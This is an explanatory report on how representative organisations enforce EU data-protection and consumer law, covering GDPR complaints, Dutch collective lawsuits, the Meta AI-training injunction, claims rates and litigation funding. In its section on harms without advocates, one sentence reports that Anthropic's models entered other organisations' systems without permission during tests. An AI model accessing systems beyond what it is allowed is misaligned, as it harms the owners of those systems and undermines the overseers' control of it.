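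Correctly addressed complaints are a harder problem, because AI removes much of the effort that deters people from complaining about small losses. A person who would not spend an hour recovering €20 might spend five minutes with a chatbot. If one in a hundred of the million overcharged customers did so, their 10,000 complaints would occupy the Austrian authority for almost three years, assuming it handled them one at a time. An organisation can put the same case in one file, with better evidence. Representative organisations therefore become more useful to authorities as individual complaints become easier to make, as long as the organisations don't send thousands of automated complaints themselves.

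noyb doubts that money is the main obstacle. It points out that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and that in 2023 the authority spent almost €37 million and imposed only €1.98 million in fines. An authority isn't supposed to pay for itself, so the second comparison proves little. The first is more telling, as are the 101 complaints, where authorities with the same law and similar files ranged from deciding everything to deciding nothing. Still, an authority whose complaints double in two years will slow down however willing its staff are.

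### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with Regulation 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027. McMahon, a lawyer at McCann FitzGerald, says that differences between national procedures had hampered the system of lead authorities. Two authorities could disagree about whether a complaint was complete, or whether the complainant had a right to see the file, before anyone investigated what the company had done.

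Under the Regulation, every authority will apply the same admissibility test to cross-border complaints and will have to send them promptly to the lead authority. Complainants and companies will have the right to be heard and to see preliminary findings. *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* (Pingen, 2026) reports that authorities should normally finish an investigation within 15 months, with extensions for complex cases, or within 12 months under a simplified procedure. That would be much faster than the four and a half years the Facebook complaint took.

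European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups that includes noyb, welcomes the deadline and the duty to issue a decision in every case. But in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), EDRi argues that the lead authority keeps too much power because it can change the scope of a complaint, withhold documents as confidential and settle with the company, possibly without hearing the people affected. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*, authorities will share information with each other through an electronic file, but EDRi had wanted complainants to be able to read it too. EDRi also fears that if the Regulation fails, opponents of the GDPR will use this as a reason to weaken the GDPR.

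The rule on early resolution matters most to representative organisations. According to Mondaq, an authority will be able to close a complaint early if the alleged breach has already stopped, although the complainant can object. This is quicker and better for someone who wants her own data deleted, but an organisation that complained to establish a rule for a whole industry could have its case closed because one company stopped the practice.

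Austria's experience suggests that deadlines help, though authorities can easily miss them. The Austrian authority already had to decide complaints within six months, yet it took almost a year and a half to decide the first of the 101 complaints. Even so, it was the first authority in Europe to decide any of them. A deadline gives complainants a firm date after which they can sue, but an organisation with lawyers is much more likely to do so than a person with a €20 grievance.

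The Regulation covers only enforcement actions that authorities open after 2 April 2027, so noyb's 408 pending cases will continue under the old rules. An organisation with a cross-border complaint ready in early 2027 might do better to wait a few weeks before filing.

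## What representative actions in court have achieved

An organisation can sue a company directly instead of waiting for a data protection authority to act. It may seek an injunction, redress or both, and the results differ so much that a single success rate would mean little. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where organisations have won a fair number of court orders since 2020, but none of the lawsuits that finished in the first five years led to collective damages.

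### Ninety-five Dutch lawsuits

When the Netherlands introduced the WAMCA, its law on collective damages claims, the government promised to evaluate it after five years. *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025) covers the 95 lawsuits brought under the law from 1 January 2020 to 30 April 2025 and analyses the published judgments. The count should be nearly complete, because organisations must enter these lawsuits in a public register. The study also used six focus groups and a questionnaire to gather the views of lawyers, judges, organisations and defendants, but not of the people whom the organisations represent.

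Dutch law gives representative organisations two routes to court. On the regular route, they can claim damages but must pass every admissibility test. A lighter route excludes damages and is open to actions with a non-commercial aim and very little money at stake, and to some others whose nature calls for it. Organisations have used the lighter route to challenge ethnic profiling, aircraft noise and plans to cut off drinking water to households with children.

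| Ordinary lawsuits up to 30 April 2025 | Lighter route | Regular route |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 29 | 24 |
| Finished | 16 (55%) | 5 (21%) |
| Court let the organisation sue | 25 | 10 |
| Average time to the first admissibility decision | 401 days | 554 days |

The table leaves out urgent proceedings and lawsuits that courts had not yet assigned to a route. A lawsuit counts as finished when a court has given a final ruling and nobody has appealed, even if the court refused to hear the case. The 55% is therefore not a success rate. Two of the five finished regular actions ended with such a refusal.

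The average of 554 days covers only the 13 regular actions in which the first court had decided on admissibility. Nine more were still waiting for that decision, two of them since 2020, so the true average will be longer. BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, mistakenly gives 554 days as the average for collective actions in general, which was 449 days.

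None of the lawsuits that had finished by the end of April 2025 led to collective damages. In one unfinished case, a court had awarded damages against a holiday park, and four weeks later an appeal court also ordered the park to compensate tenants. The park had not told them before they signed that it was about to restructure the site and end their leases. The appeal court left the amounts to be decided in separate proceedings.

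### Why the lighter route was faster

In law, the two routes differ mainly in how much an organisation must prove about itself. On the regular route, the court examines its internal supervision, funding, expertise and accounts. On the lighter route, the organisation must still be representative but can skip most of the other checks. Skipping them seems to have saved about five months.

Five months is too little to explain why more than half of the lawsuits finished on one route and about a fifth on the other. Claims for damages probably explain the rest of the gap. Of the 22 regular actions whose claims the researchers could identify, 21 sought damages. A case is over once a court orders the border police to stop selecting travellers by ethnicity, but a court that finds a pricing algorithm overcharged customers still has to decide who they are, how much each one lost and how the company will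 pay them. A defendant facing a large damages claim also has more reason to contest every step, and half of the appeals in ordinary lawsuits were about admissibility and other procedural points.

The organisations differ too. Groups with a long record bring most of the lighter actions, and a judge can assess them more easily than a foundation set up for one lawsuit. Applying the lighter test to a damages claim would therefore not be enough to make it finish as fast as a noise complaint.

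Even lighter actions took more than a year to get past admissibility. The WAMCA's three-month wait for rival claims applies to them too. If the court lets the lawsuit proceed, it appoints a lead organisation, defines the group, lets people opt out and has the parties try to settle before it considers whether the defendant broke the law. These steps make sense when several foundations compete to claim damages from the same company, but no rival had ever registered during the waiting period in a lighter action. Opting out can also be meaningless, because a police force that stops profiling travellers stops for all of them. Rijnhout and colleagues recommend letting judges skip such steps.

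WODC's *Voorfase bij collectieve schadevergoeding kan korter*, a factsheet from the research centre that commissioned the evaluation, suggests that checking the organisations took so long that no Dutch damages action could finish. A Slovenian case was also slow. In February 2026 a consumer group there reported that a court had dismissed its claim against a bank at the approval stage, almost four years after it sued. But a separate admissibility stage does not have to be slow. According to BEUC, eleven EU states have one and eleven do not, and Latvia, which has one, gives a judge ten days to decide whether to accept a claim.

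### How often organisations win court orders

In the finished lawsuits on the lighter route, Dutch courts ordered the defendant to do something in seven cases and refused to do so in five. They prohibited something in four cases and refused to in three. Organisations thus won slightly more than half the time, although the numbers are small and exclude cases still under appeal.

Organisations did much worse in an older and larger group of cases. Dutch courts of first instance decided 78 public-interest lawsuits against the state between 1994 and 2023, and rejected everything the organisation asked for in 57 of them. In many of these lawsuits, organisations asked judges to overrule government policy, which is harder than persuading them to stop a company from breaking a specific rule.

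In Germany, environmental associations can challenge permits for projects such as roads and power plants without showing harm to any of their members. Alexander Schmidt and Michael Zschiesche, who studied these lawsuits for the government's environmental advisers, found that associations won at least partly in almost half of the cases decided between 2013 and 2016. Ordinary claimants in the administrative courts succeed in roughly one case in eight.

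The comparison favours the associations because they bring only a few dozen lawsuits a year and can choose the permits with the clearest mistakes, while an ordinary claimant has only her own case and may have no lawyer. It is still good evidence against the fear that organisations with a right to sue will bring large numbers of hopeless cases. But winning does not always stop the project, because the authority can often correct the mistake and issue the permit again.

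Consumer organisations have had a similar experience with unfair contract terms. In June 2026 the Austrian consumer association VKI announced that the country's Supreme Court had found 14 of 15 Ryanair fee clauses unlawful, including €55 for checking in at the airport and €15 for a boarding pass. The ruling protects future passengers automatically, but a passenger who has already paid the €55 has to claim it back. VKI offers a template letter for doing so.

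### Eleven days to stop Meta's AI training

An organisation that objects to AI training needs an urgent injunction because an ordinary lawsuit would take too long. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe on 27 May. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May. The court heard the parties on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

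German law lets the organisation sue over GDPR breaches without any user's instruction, so the court heard its case, but it lost on the merits. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that the GDPR allows if the company has a lawful purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and its interest is not outweighed by the interests of the people concerned.

The court accepted Meta's purpose of offering an AI assistant suited to regional habits. Verbraucherzentrale NRW argued that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data instead, or only what users typed to its AI, but the judges saw no reliable alternative that would work as well. In weighing the interests, they noted that the posts were already public, that Meta would remove some identifying details and that users had about six weeks to object. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection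 commissioner, told the court that he also considered training on posts published after mid-2024 legally possible.

The court acknowledged several weak points in Meta's position but did not think they outweighed Meta's interest. A user's objection does not protect a friend or child who appears in someone else's photo, and schools and clubs could not object at all. People who had posted before late June 2024 had no reason to expect that Meta would train AI on their posts, and Meta could remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent.

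The urgency of the proceedings also helped Meta. In an urgent case, judges only have to find a fact more likely than not, and they rely on the documents and statements the parties can produce in time. Meta submitted a sworn statement that its objection form worked. Verbraucherzentrale NRW reported that individual users had trouble with it, but the court found these reports insufficient. If the organisation had asked 500 volunteers to fill in the form and recorded how many failed, it would have had much stronger evidence.

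An urgent case also leaves no time to ask the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the law. The Cologne judges had to decide for themselves whether Meta was breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to combine personal data from different services without consent. They concluded that a company "combines" data only if it links information about the same person, so putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set was allowed. They acknowledged that some German scholars disagree.

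The ruling is final, although either side could still raise the question in ordinary proceedings. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Meta has been training on its users' public posts since 27 May 2025.

The Dutch foundation SOMI then asked the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig to stop the training, and the court refused on 12 August 2025. It held that the matter was not urgent because SOMI had waited too long after Meta made its plans public. It did not decide whether the training was lawful.

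An organisation that wants to stop AI training in this way has very little time. Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied within four weeks of Meta's announcement, and its evidence about the objection form was thin. A group that spends three months gathering better evidence risks the same outcome as SOMI. Organisations can avoid this by preparing before the company sets a date. Meta had announced much the same plan in June 2024 and then postponed it, which gave them ten months to work out what they would have to prove.

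### What Volkswagen drivers received

Germany's largest success for redress came from a lawsuit in which the court could not award money. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during tests. About 2.4 million of these cars were on German roads. On 1 November 2018, the first day German law allowed it, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations asked a court in Braunschweig to declare Volkswagen liable. Car owners could join for free by entering their names in a public register, but each would still have had to claim compensation afterwards.

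Volkswagen settled on 28 February 2020, before the court ruled. It offered about 260,000 registered owners between €1,350 and €6,257 per car, depending on the model and its age. About 240,000 accepted, at a total cost of around €750 million. Owners who had bought their cars after 2015 received no offer.

The settlement took 16 months, far less than the Dutch actions, but the organisation started with unusual advantages. Regulators had already found the cheating, Volkswagen had admitted it, and every victim could prove ownership with a car registration. Someone overcharged by a hidden algorithm has none of these advantages.

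The settlement may not have been a good deal for every owner. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled, in an individual lawsuit, that a buyer could return an affected car and recover the purchase price minus a deduction for use. Owners who had accepted the settlement three months earlier had given up that option, but they had avoided the risk of losing in court and could keep their cars.

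Since October 2023, German organisations have been able to claim redress directly, without each consumer having to sue afterwards. One of them, the consumer centre of Saxony, sued Amazon over its decision to add advertising to Prime Video and charge €2.99 to avoid it, which affected about 17 million people. The Bavarian Supreme Court dismissed the action in July 2026 because Amazon's terms had not said clearly enough that the service was free of advertising. The consumer centre has appealed.

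### How much redress reaches people

The value of redress to the people harmed depends on how many of them collect it:

average redress per person harmed = share who claim × payment per claimant

In the Volkswagen case, about 10% of the affected cars led to a payment. The average payment was about €3,100, or about €310 per car across all affected cars. The rate is much higher if only owners who received an offer are counted, since 92% of them accepted, but those owners had already registered.

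*Consumers and Class Actions* (US Federal Trade Commission, 2019) has the best data on claims rates. It studied 149 American settlements using records from the companies that administer them. American class actions normally bind everyone who does not opt out, but people often have to submit a claim to get paid. In the settlements that required this, the median claims rate was 9%, and the average weighted by number of recipients was 4%. About 10% of people claimed after receiving a claim form by post, compared with about 3% after an email.

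These rates are shares of the people who received a notice. They do not cover settlements where nobody knows whom to notify, such as a case for everyone with a certain cookie on their device. The rates in those settlements are probably lower.

The formula shows what this would mean for a pricing algorithm that overcharged a million people by €20 each.

| Case | Share who claim | Payment per claimant | Average per person harmed |
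|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen settlement | 10% | €3,100 | €310 |
| €20 overcharge, 4% claim | 4% | €20 | €0.80 |
| €20 overcharge, 9% claim | 9% | €20 | €1.80 |
| €20 overcharge, company credits 95% of accounts | 95% | €20 | €19.00 |

With a 4% claims rate, the customers would receive €800,000 of the €20 million they lost. If the company keeps the unclaimed money, it will have gained more than €19 million by breaking the law, even though the organisation won the case.

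Claims can fall well below 4% of the money available. In 2024 the train operator Stagecoach South Western Trains agreed to pay up to £25 million to passengers in the London area. The lawsuit alleged that passengers had paid twice for parts of journeys their Travelcards already covered. Passengers claimed about £216,000, less than 1% of the maximum. Few people keep evidence of train tickets they bought years ago, and the sums were small.

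The organisation can help its group more by negotiating how the company pays than by negotiating a larger amount. In the overcharging case, a settlement that credits €10 to 95% of accounts gives people €9.50 on average, almost twelve times as much as a full refund that 4% of them claim. This works only if the company knows who its victims are. A shop with customer accounts knows, and so does an employer whose software rejected job applicants. An advertising company that knows people only by their cookies may have no way to pay them.

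### Eighty billion euros in claims

Claims under the GDPR face a further difficulty, because the organisation has to show that people suffered damage, not only that the GDPR was breached. Between 2020 and July 2026, Dutch organisations brought 16 collective GDPR actions, with claims estimated to total €80 billion or more. BEUC cites an article on these cases that describes how hard it is to establish damage for a whole group when people have lost control of their data or fear it will be misused.

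CMS's *Netherlands court dismisses mass damage claims in data protection case* describes an Amsterdam judgment that followed an EU Court of Justice ruling that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not count as damage. The court found the claim inadmissible because the people affected had not provided enough proof. According to CMS, organisations in such cases typically ask for between €500 and €2,500 per person.

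An article on the academic blog Transformative Private Law argues that the GDPR is flexible enough to allow full compensation for collective harm, since large-scale breaches may cause distinct kinds of harm that courts ought to recognise. That reading of the law may be right, but judges would have to put a monetary value on harm they have so far found hard to measure. A modest claim might make their task easier. If a court awarded €10 to each of five million people, the company would owe €50 million, enough to matter to most companies. Professionals who took part in the Dutch evaluation said that a case becomes impossible to settle when the claims are too broad or too high.

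### Does the Netherlands have too many lawsuits?

Business critics see the same record as a warning. The most detailed version of their case is *Collective Action in the Netherlands*, published by ECIPE, a think tank in Brussels. In it, Guinea, Pandya and Sharma argue that the country has become a magnet for mass litigation, and that new EU rules on defective products, which now cover software and AI, will bring more. They count an average of five collective lawsuits a year between 2008 and 2019 and 22 a year since the WAMCA took effect.

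Rijnhout and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the number of lawsuits seems to have fallen. The two counts are close for the years since 2020, with 18 to 20 lawsuits a year in the evaluation, but differ for earlier years. For those, the evaluation relies on earlier research that found about 25 a year, while ECIPE's database contains only one lawsuit for 2018 and one for 2019.

ECIPE's older figures are probably too low because the public register began with the WAMCA, and researchers have to find earlier lawsuits one by one. The new register may have made lawsuits easier to find, which could explain the jump from one in 2019 to 32 in 2021. The fall reported in the evaluation is small, and it is safer to conclude only that the new law has not caused a surge. The total also doesn't show a change in what organisations ask for, since nobody could bring a collective claim for damages before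 2020.

Guinea and colleagues also list 14 Dutch lawsuits against companies already sued in the United States, as evidence that organisations import American cases. Several of the Dutch cases have little in common with their American counterparts except the defendant. The list pairs the Dutch cookie case against Oracle with an American lawsuit by Oracle's shareholders, and the Dutch data protection case against Amazon with one about Prime deliveries. The Dutch evaluation found no sign so far that the law was attracting foreign parties.

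ECIPE's largest estimate is that more litigation could reduce the value of 31 innovative companies based in the Netherlands by €5.5 billion. The calculation uses a US study in which highly innovative companies lost 2.8% of their market value within three days of a class action. ECIPE assumes that the Dutch effect could reach 30% of this, or 0.84%, and applies it to the companies' combined value of €654 billion. It has no Dutch evidence for the 30%, and the total assumes that all 31 companies are sued. The US study looked at lawsuits by shareholders, which differ from claims by customers. Even when a share price does fall, part of the loss may be money that the company owes to people it harmed.

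The think tank's evidence is stronger on the cost of individual cases. It reports that drafting the summons for a Dutch collective action costs between €150,000 and €500,000, and that a company that wins recovers only a small fraction of its legal expenses. If the summons cost €500,000, the claim over the €20 overcharge would cost at least that much to bring and, at a 4% claims rate, customers would receive €800,000.

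Guinea and colleagues warn that delivering redress through the courts can cost more than consumers receive. The lawsuits that finished in the first five years of the WAMCA produced no collective damages, so their costs exceeded the damages. Nobody knows how much they cost, because the evaluation did not measure the costs to organisations, companies or courts, though it recommends doing so. Much of the expense so far has gone on arguments about whether an organisation may sue, so deciding this faster would save companies money as well.

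## Funding, choice of cases and capture

A representative organisation has to pay staff and lawyers for years before a case produces anything, and the people it represents usually pay nothing. Whoever covers the costs can influence which cases the organisation takes and how it settles them.

### Who pays for noyb

noyb took in about €1.56 million in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, mostly from private supporters.

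| Source of noyb's income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting members | €489,032 | €505,575 |
| Single donations | €568,857 | €655,875 |
| Project grants and institutional funding | €159,399 | €327,339 |
| Institutional members | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| Sponsorship and other income | €35,604 | €25,067 |
| Total | €1,297,893 | €1,558,856 |

The roughly 5,400 supporting members pay a little under €100 a year each on average, so noyb doesn't depend on any one of them. Single donations bring in more. noyb says they come from individuals and small and medium-sized companies but reports only the total, so a reader can't tell whether the money came from many donors or mostly from a few. The Belgian authority would have needed that detail to support its suspicion that donors steer noyb.

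Grants to noyb doubled in a year, rising from 12% of its income to 21%. They came from the Austrian social affairs ministry and from funders such as the foundation Luminate. A grant usually has an agreed purpose, which gives the funder some say over the work even if it never interferes with a case. Public money carries a further risk because the organisation may have to complain about the state that funds it. noyb did name Austria's education ministry in its complaint about Microsoft's school software, which is mildly reassuring, although the grant comes from a different ministry.

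Company donations can be less dependable than individual ones. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, raised more from individual donors in 2025 but lost a major corporate donor, and its preliminary result was lower than expected, according to its *Supporters & finances*.

noyb's budget suits complaints better than large lawsuits. Four-fifths of its spending in 2025 went on staff. In 2024 it spent €128,585 on outside lawyers, court fees and similar costs, and in 2025 less than €50,000. Matheson's *Consumer representative actions second Irish qualified entity designated*, a law firm's commentary, doubts that noyb can afford representative actions in Ireland without outside investors.

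Groups that work on AI are also short of people who understand the technology. The European AI & Society Fund, which makes grants to such groups, commissioned a study of what they would need to influence the EU's AI Act. The study, *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), found that some of the necessary research required technical skills that many organisations lacked. It recommended that funders match technical experts with groups on well-defined tasks, pay for test cases, and offer emergency money outside the usual grant cycles because much of the work was already under way.

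The study drew on legal analysis and conversations with people in the field. It did not survey budgets, so it can't show how large the funding shortage is. Its recommendation to map which groups were already active and which work was already funded suggests that nobody had a complete overview in 2024.

### The funder's test

Commercial third-party funders can pay for lawsuits that no charity could afford. They usually take a share of the proceeds, and get nothing if the case fails. Osborne Clarke's *Litigation funding in class actions under the WAMCA* (2026) explains that Dutch organisations turn to them because members' contributions rarely cover a large case and Dutch lawyers may not, in principle, work entirely for a success fee.

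A funder that wants to make money will invest only if

chance of winning × funder's share × damages > cost

If a case costs €3 million, has a 40% chance of winning and gives the funder 25% of the damages, the funder's expected payout is 10% of the amount claimed, before costs.

| Case | Damages claimed | Funder's expected income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim | €5 million | €0.5 million | Refuse |
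| One million customers overcharged by €20 | €20 million | €2 million | Refuse |
| Large claim | €100 million | €10 million | Fund |
| Injunction | None | None | Refuse |

The customers in the overcharging case would recover €8 million on average, well above the €3 million cost, so the case is worth bringing. The funder refuses because it would receive only a quarter of the recovery, or €2 million on average. With these numbers, the same would happen to every case worth between €7.5 million and €30 million.

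The funder would need more than 37.5% of the damages to take the €20 million case, which would leave less for the customers. Osborne Clarke reports that Dutch courts have several times cited about 10% to 25% as acceptable in principle. Austria has set no percentage limit, according to Knoetzl and McGoldrick (2025) in *Collective Redress and Class Actions 2025*, so an Austrian funder might take the case. A cheaper procedure would help without reducing the customers' share. If the same case cost €1 million, the funder would accept it for 25% of the damages.

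An injunction fails the test however little the case costs, because it produces no damages to share. It might save the million customers another €20 million next year, but the funder gets none of that. Even if the losing company repays the legal costs, the funder only gets its own money back.

At the other extreme, the test favours enormous claims with poor prospects. noyb has calculated that damages of €500 for each of Meta's roughly 400 million monthly users in Europe would come to about €200 billion. A funder entitled to 25% could expect €5 million from such a claim even if the chance of winning were one in ten thousand. A funder also has to allow for years of delay and for the other side's costs if it loses, and a court would be unlikely to award such a sum. But the arithmetic helps to explain why investors back data protection claims for billions of euros. Padronus, an Austrian funder,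 is paying for collective actions against Meta in Germany and Austria, in which an Austrian consumer association is the claimant. Freund, in *Padronus Finances Collective Action Against Meta Over Illegal Surveillance*, an article for the funding industry, calls it the largest collective action ever filed in the German-speaking world.

noyb is trying to manage without an investor. In its planned case against the Austrian credit agency CRIF, it will cover all the costs itself and deduct a €39 participation fee from each person's compensation if it wins, as noyb's *Secret scoring join CRIF class action now* explains. Its income then depends on how many people join and not on how much each of them lost. If the case cost €3 million and had a 40% chance, noyb would need about 192,000 participants to expect to break even. It would also have to find the €3 million in advance, nearly twice its entire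 income in 2025.

### £179 million of a £200 million settlement

Funders and the people represented both want to win, but they can disagree sharply about when to end a case. In 2016 Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard for about £14 billion in the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal on behalf of some 44 million people. He argued that Mastercard's unlawful fees on certain cross-border card payments had raised shop prices for everyone between 1992 and 2008. Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, spent more than £41 million on the case.

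After several rulings against him, Merricks agreed in December 2024 to settle for £200 million, about 1.4% of the original claim. Innsworth opposed this because it wanted to continue the case. The Tribunal approved the settlement anyway, and the dispute turned to how to divide the money.

Innsworth, the funder, proposed to offer every member of the group an equal share of about £4.50 and to take its own return from whatever they left unclaimed. The High Court of Justice noted in *Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2026) that this looked generous, but that very few people would bother to claim £4.50, so almost all the money would remain for Innsworth. Innsworth asked for £179 million, three times the sum it had agreed to invest.

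The Tribunal instead reserved £100 million for the group and offered each claimant between £45 and £70. Statistical advice suggested that about 5% of the group would claim, which would use up the £100 million. Innsworth would get back its costs of about £45.5 million and a profit of £22.5 million. Anything left would go first to the group, if more people claimed than expected, and then to the Access to Justice Foundation, a charity that pays for free legal advice.

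The Tribunal's plan is worth an average of about £2.25 per person harmed, because 95% of the group will probably receive nothing. That is a poor result, but dividing the money equally would have been worse in practice. If 5% of the group had claimed £4.50 each, they would have received about £10 million in total.

Innsworth went to the High Court and lost on 10 June 2026. The judges agreed that the Tribunal had misread an Australian case on funders' returns, confusing total return with profit, but held that a 50% profit was still reasonable for such a disappointing outcome. They also rejected Innsworth's argument that its services should be valued at the time it signed the funding agreement. Monckton Chambers' *Merricks’ Collective Settlement Proceedings* (2026), a note by Merricks's barrister, adds that Innsworth might have lost everything if the case had continued, because the Tribunal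 found in a later case that most merchants had not been shown to have passed the fees on to their customers.

Zekaria (2026) reports in *Innsworth ruling clarifies UK antitrust court control over claim funders' returns* that funders warn the ruling could undermine the British system. Their concern about incentives is reasonable, because a funder loses its whole investment in failed cases and so needs high profits from successful ones. If a court reduces those profits afterwards, every future investment becomes less attractive. The Tribunal acknowledged this risk and stressed that its decision was not a guide for better settlements. Guaranteeing funders three times their investment would have protected them, but it would have left the people harmed with at most £21 million.

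A guaranteed return can also lead a funder to settle too early. Suppose a contract gives the funder the first €9 million from a €100 million claim with a 40% chance of success, and the defendant offers €20 million. The funder would receive €9 million from the settlement, compared with €3.6 million on average from a trial, so it would accept the offer if the decision were its own. The group would receive €11 million from the settlement, compared with €36.4 million on average from a trial.

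### Who controls the lawsuit?

Where national law allows outside funding, Article 10 of the European Union's Representative Actions Directive requires states to ensure that a funder does not unduly influence an organisation's decisions, including decisions about settlement, to the detriment of consumers. A funder may not pay for a lawsuit against its competitor or against a company on which it depends. The organisation must give the court a financial overview listing the sources of money for the lawsuit. If there are justified doubts about compliance, the court can examine the arrangement, order the organisation to change or refuse the funding, and, if necessary, reject its right to bring the case. Consumers keep their own claims if that happens.

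According to the Directive's preamble, organisations may accept ordinary donations, equal contributions from members and crowdfunding, provided they are open about this funding and remain independent. Article 10 covers only actions for redress, so in injunction cases a court has to rely on the Directive's general criteria for qualified entities.

Dutch judges have the most experience of applying such rules. They look at who decides on strategy and settlement, whether the lawyers take instructions only from the organisation's board, and whether the funder's reward is excessive. In a case against Mercedes over diesel emissions, the Amsterdam District Court ordered two foundations to hand over their complete funding agreements. It let them withhold only their budgets from Mercedes. This was sensible, because a defendant that knows when its opponent will run out of money can prolong the case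 until then.

On 23 December 2025 the Court of Appeal in The Hague refused to hear a foundation's claim for compensation on behalf of investors in Airbus. According to Osborne Clarke, the commercial parties behind the case had extensive rights to be informed and consulted about strategy and settlements, and did virtually all the work, while the foundation served mainly as a legal vehicle. Clifford Chance (2025), which defended Airbus, summarises the ruling as finding that the funders had too much influence. The judges based this conclusion on the contracts and the division of work, and did not need proof that a funder had dictated a decision.

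SOMI, a Dutch foundation that also sued Meta in Germany, has brought privacy actions in several EU countries. At an Amsterdam hearing in its case against X, it emerged that SOMI's funding arrangements covered those other actions too. Houthoff reports that on 27 May 2026 the court expressed doubts about whether SOMI sufficiently protected the people it represents, and asked how much money was available and how much control SOMI had kept.

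The court was right to ask for more information before deciding. A funder that pays for only one of an organisation's cases can threaten to withdraw from that case. If it pays for all of them, an organisation that refuses a settlement with X might have to drop its lawsuits against other companies too. The funder may also prefer a quick settlement in one country because it needs the money for a case in another. But a portfolio can also make a funder more patient, since it can survive losing one case. The effect depends on the contract, which is why the court wanted to know more.

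The EU's top court may soon consider whether competition lawsuits backed by investment funds infringe the EU's rules on competition and collective actions (Comte, 2026, *Litigation funding faces first review at EU’s top court*).

### Which harms have no advocate

Organisations that don't depend on investors also choose cases by expected results. noyb looks for projects that affect as many people as possible, have a high chance of success and achieve a lot for the effort, so it targets the biggest companies. It reasons that it shouldn't spend donors' money on cases it will probably lose, and that a lost case can set privacy back. It makes an exception for cases that could settle an important legal question. These are good rules for one organisation, but if every organisation followed them, nobody would act for a small group with a difficult case against an obscure company.

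Specialisation further narrows the choice of cases. Houthoff counts nine Dutch qualified entities. Five are dedicated to privacy, and a sixth has also brought a privacy action. Privacy attracts organisations because the GDPR expressly provides for representation, outsiders can often see the breach, and a single practice may affect millions of people. An organisation staffed by privacy lawyers will tend to see AI as a personal data problem, because that is the part they can take to court.

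| AI harm | Who might act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model on users' posts | Privacy and consumer groups | Speed, since several groups are willing |
| A chatbot produces sexual images of real people | Foundations against online abuse | An injunction brings in no money |
| A hiring tool unfairly rejects applicants | Trade unions and equality groups | Applicants aren't yet employees, and aren't acting as consumers |
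| An AI agent damages a small shop's website | Trade associations | The Directive protects consumers and excludes traders |
| A model might cause a serious accident | AI safety groups | Nobody has suffered damage yet |

Representative organisations do sometimes bring unprofitable cases. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, summoned xAI and X on 24 February 2026 over images made by the chatbot Grok. The Amsterdam District Court issued an interim ban 30 days later (*Interim Judgement*, 2026). The ban protects people living in the Netherlands and also covers making and distributing the images there. No investor would have funded this case for a share of damages. Offlimits could bring it because an organisation devoted to the problem already existed, the harm was easy to see, and the public immediately understood what was wrong with it.

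People at risk from an AI accident have the weakest prospects of representation. An accident that hasn't happened produces no damages, and the danger may involve no personal data. Foundations could fund this work, but they have their own priorities. Iwańska and colleagues advised funders to consider "concerns related to longtermist/effective altruism groups", meaning organisations that concentrate on catastrophic risks and the long-term future. They feared that such groups would draw attention away from harm that AI is already causing. The European AI & Society Fund said it was developing its grants with the study's recommendations in mind.

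That worry was reasonable when money was short and people were already losing benefits because of algorithms. The division between present harm and future danger looks less clear now that Anthropic's models have entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. Other foundations do fund groups that work on catastrophic risk. But a funder that sorts organisations by their philosophy may overlook a group whose engineers can examine the company safeguards that hospital patients depend on.

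### A third player against capture

Regulators can be captured as well as representatives. A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may come to serve them. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed public-interest groups as a remedy in *Tripartism* (1991). They wanted the law to give such a group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue or prosecute.

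Their argument starts from a two-player game. The company either complies with the purpose of the rules or evades them. The regulator is either flexible and overlooks trivial faults, or strict and punishes every one. Each cell of the table gives the company's payoff first, then the regulator's. The numbers are invented, but their ranking follows the standard version of the game.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
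|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the company and the regulator met only once, the company would evade and the regulator would be strict, because each does better that way whatever the other does. Each would score 1. But they meet for years, and each can punish the other's bad behaviour next time, so they can settle into a pattern where the company complies, the regulator is flexible, and each scores 3. The public benefits too, because the company obeys the rules that matter and nobody wastes time on the rest.

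Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the long, friendly relationship that makes this cooperation possible also makes capture possible. Suppose the company offers the regulator's officials a benefit, such as the prospect of a well-paid job or a quiet life, which raises their payoff from 0 to 4 if they stay flexible while it evades. If providing the benefit reduces the company's payoff from 5 to 4, both players get 4 instead of 3. Neither then has a reason to stop, and the evasion harms the public.

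A third player can break this arrangement because it gains nothing from it. Suppose a group discovers the evasion and sues. The lawsuit reduces the company's payoff from 4 to 1 and embarrasses the regulator, whose payoff falls from 4 to 2. Both would have done better by cooperating honestly. If they expect the group to sue, they have no reason to collude, and the group may never have to go to court.

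The threat of a lawsuit works only if the group is likely to detect evasion. If it detects one case in ten, the company's expected loss from lawsuits is 0.3, and it still does better by evading than by complying. With these numbers, the group has to detect more than one case in three to change that. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted the group to see the regulator's files. In Europe, organisations can complain and sue but have no general right to see the authority's files.

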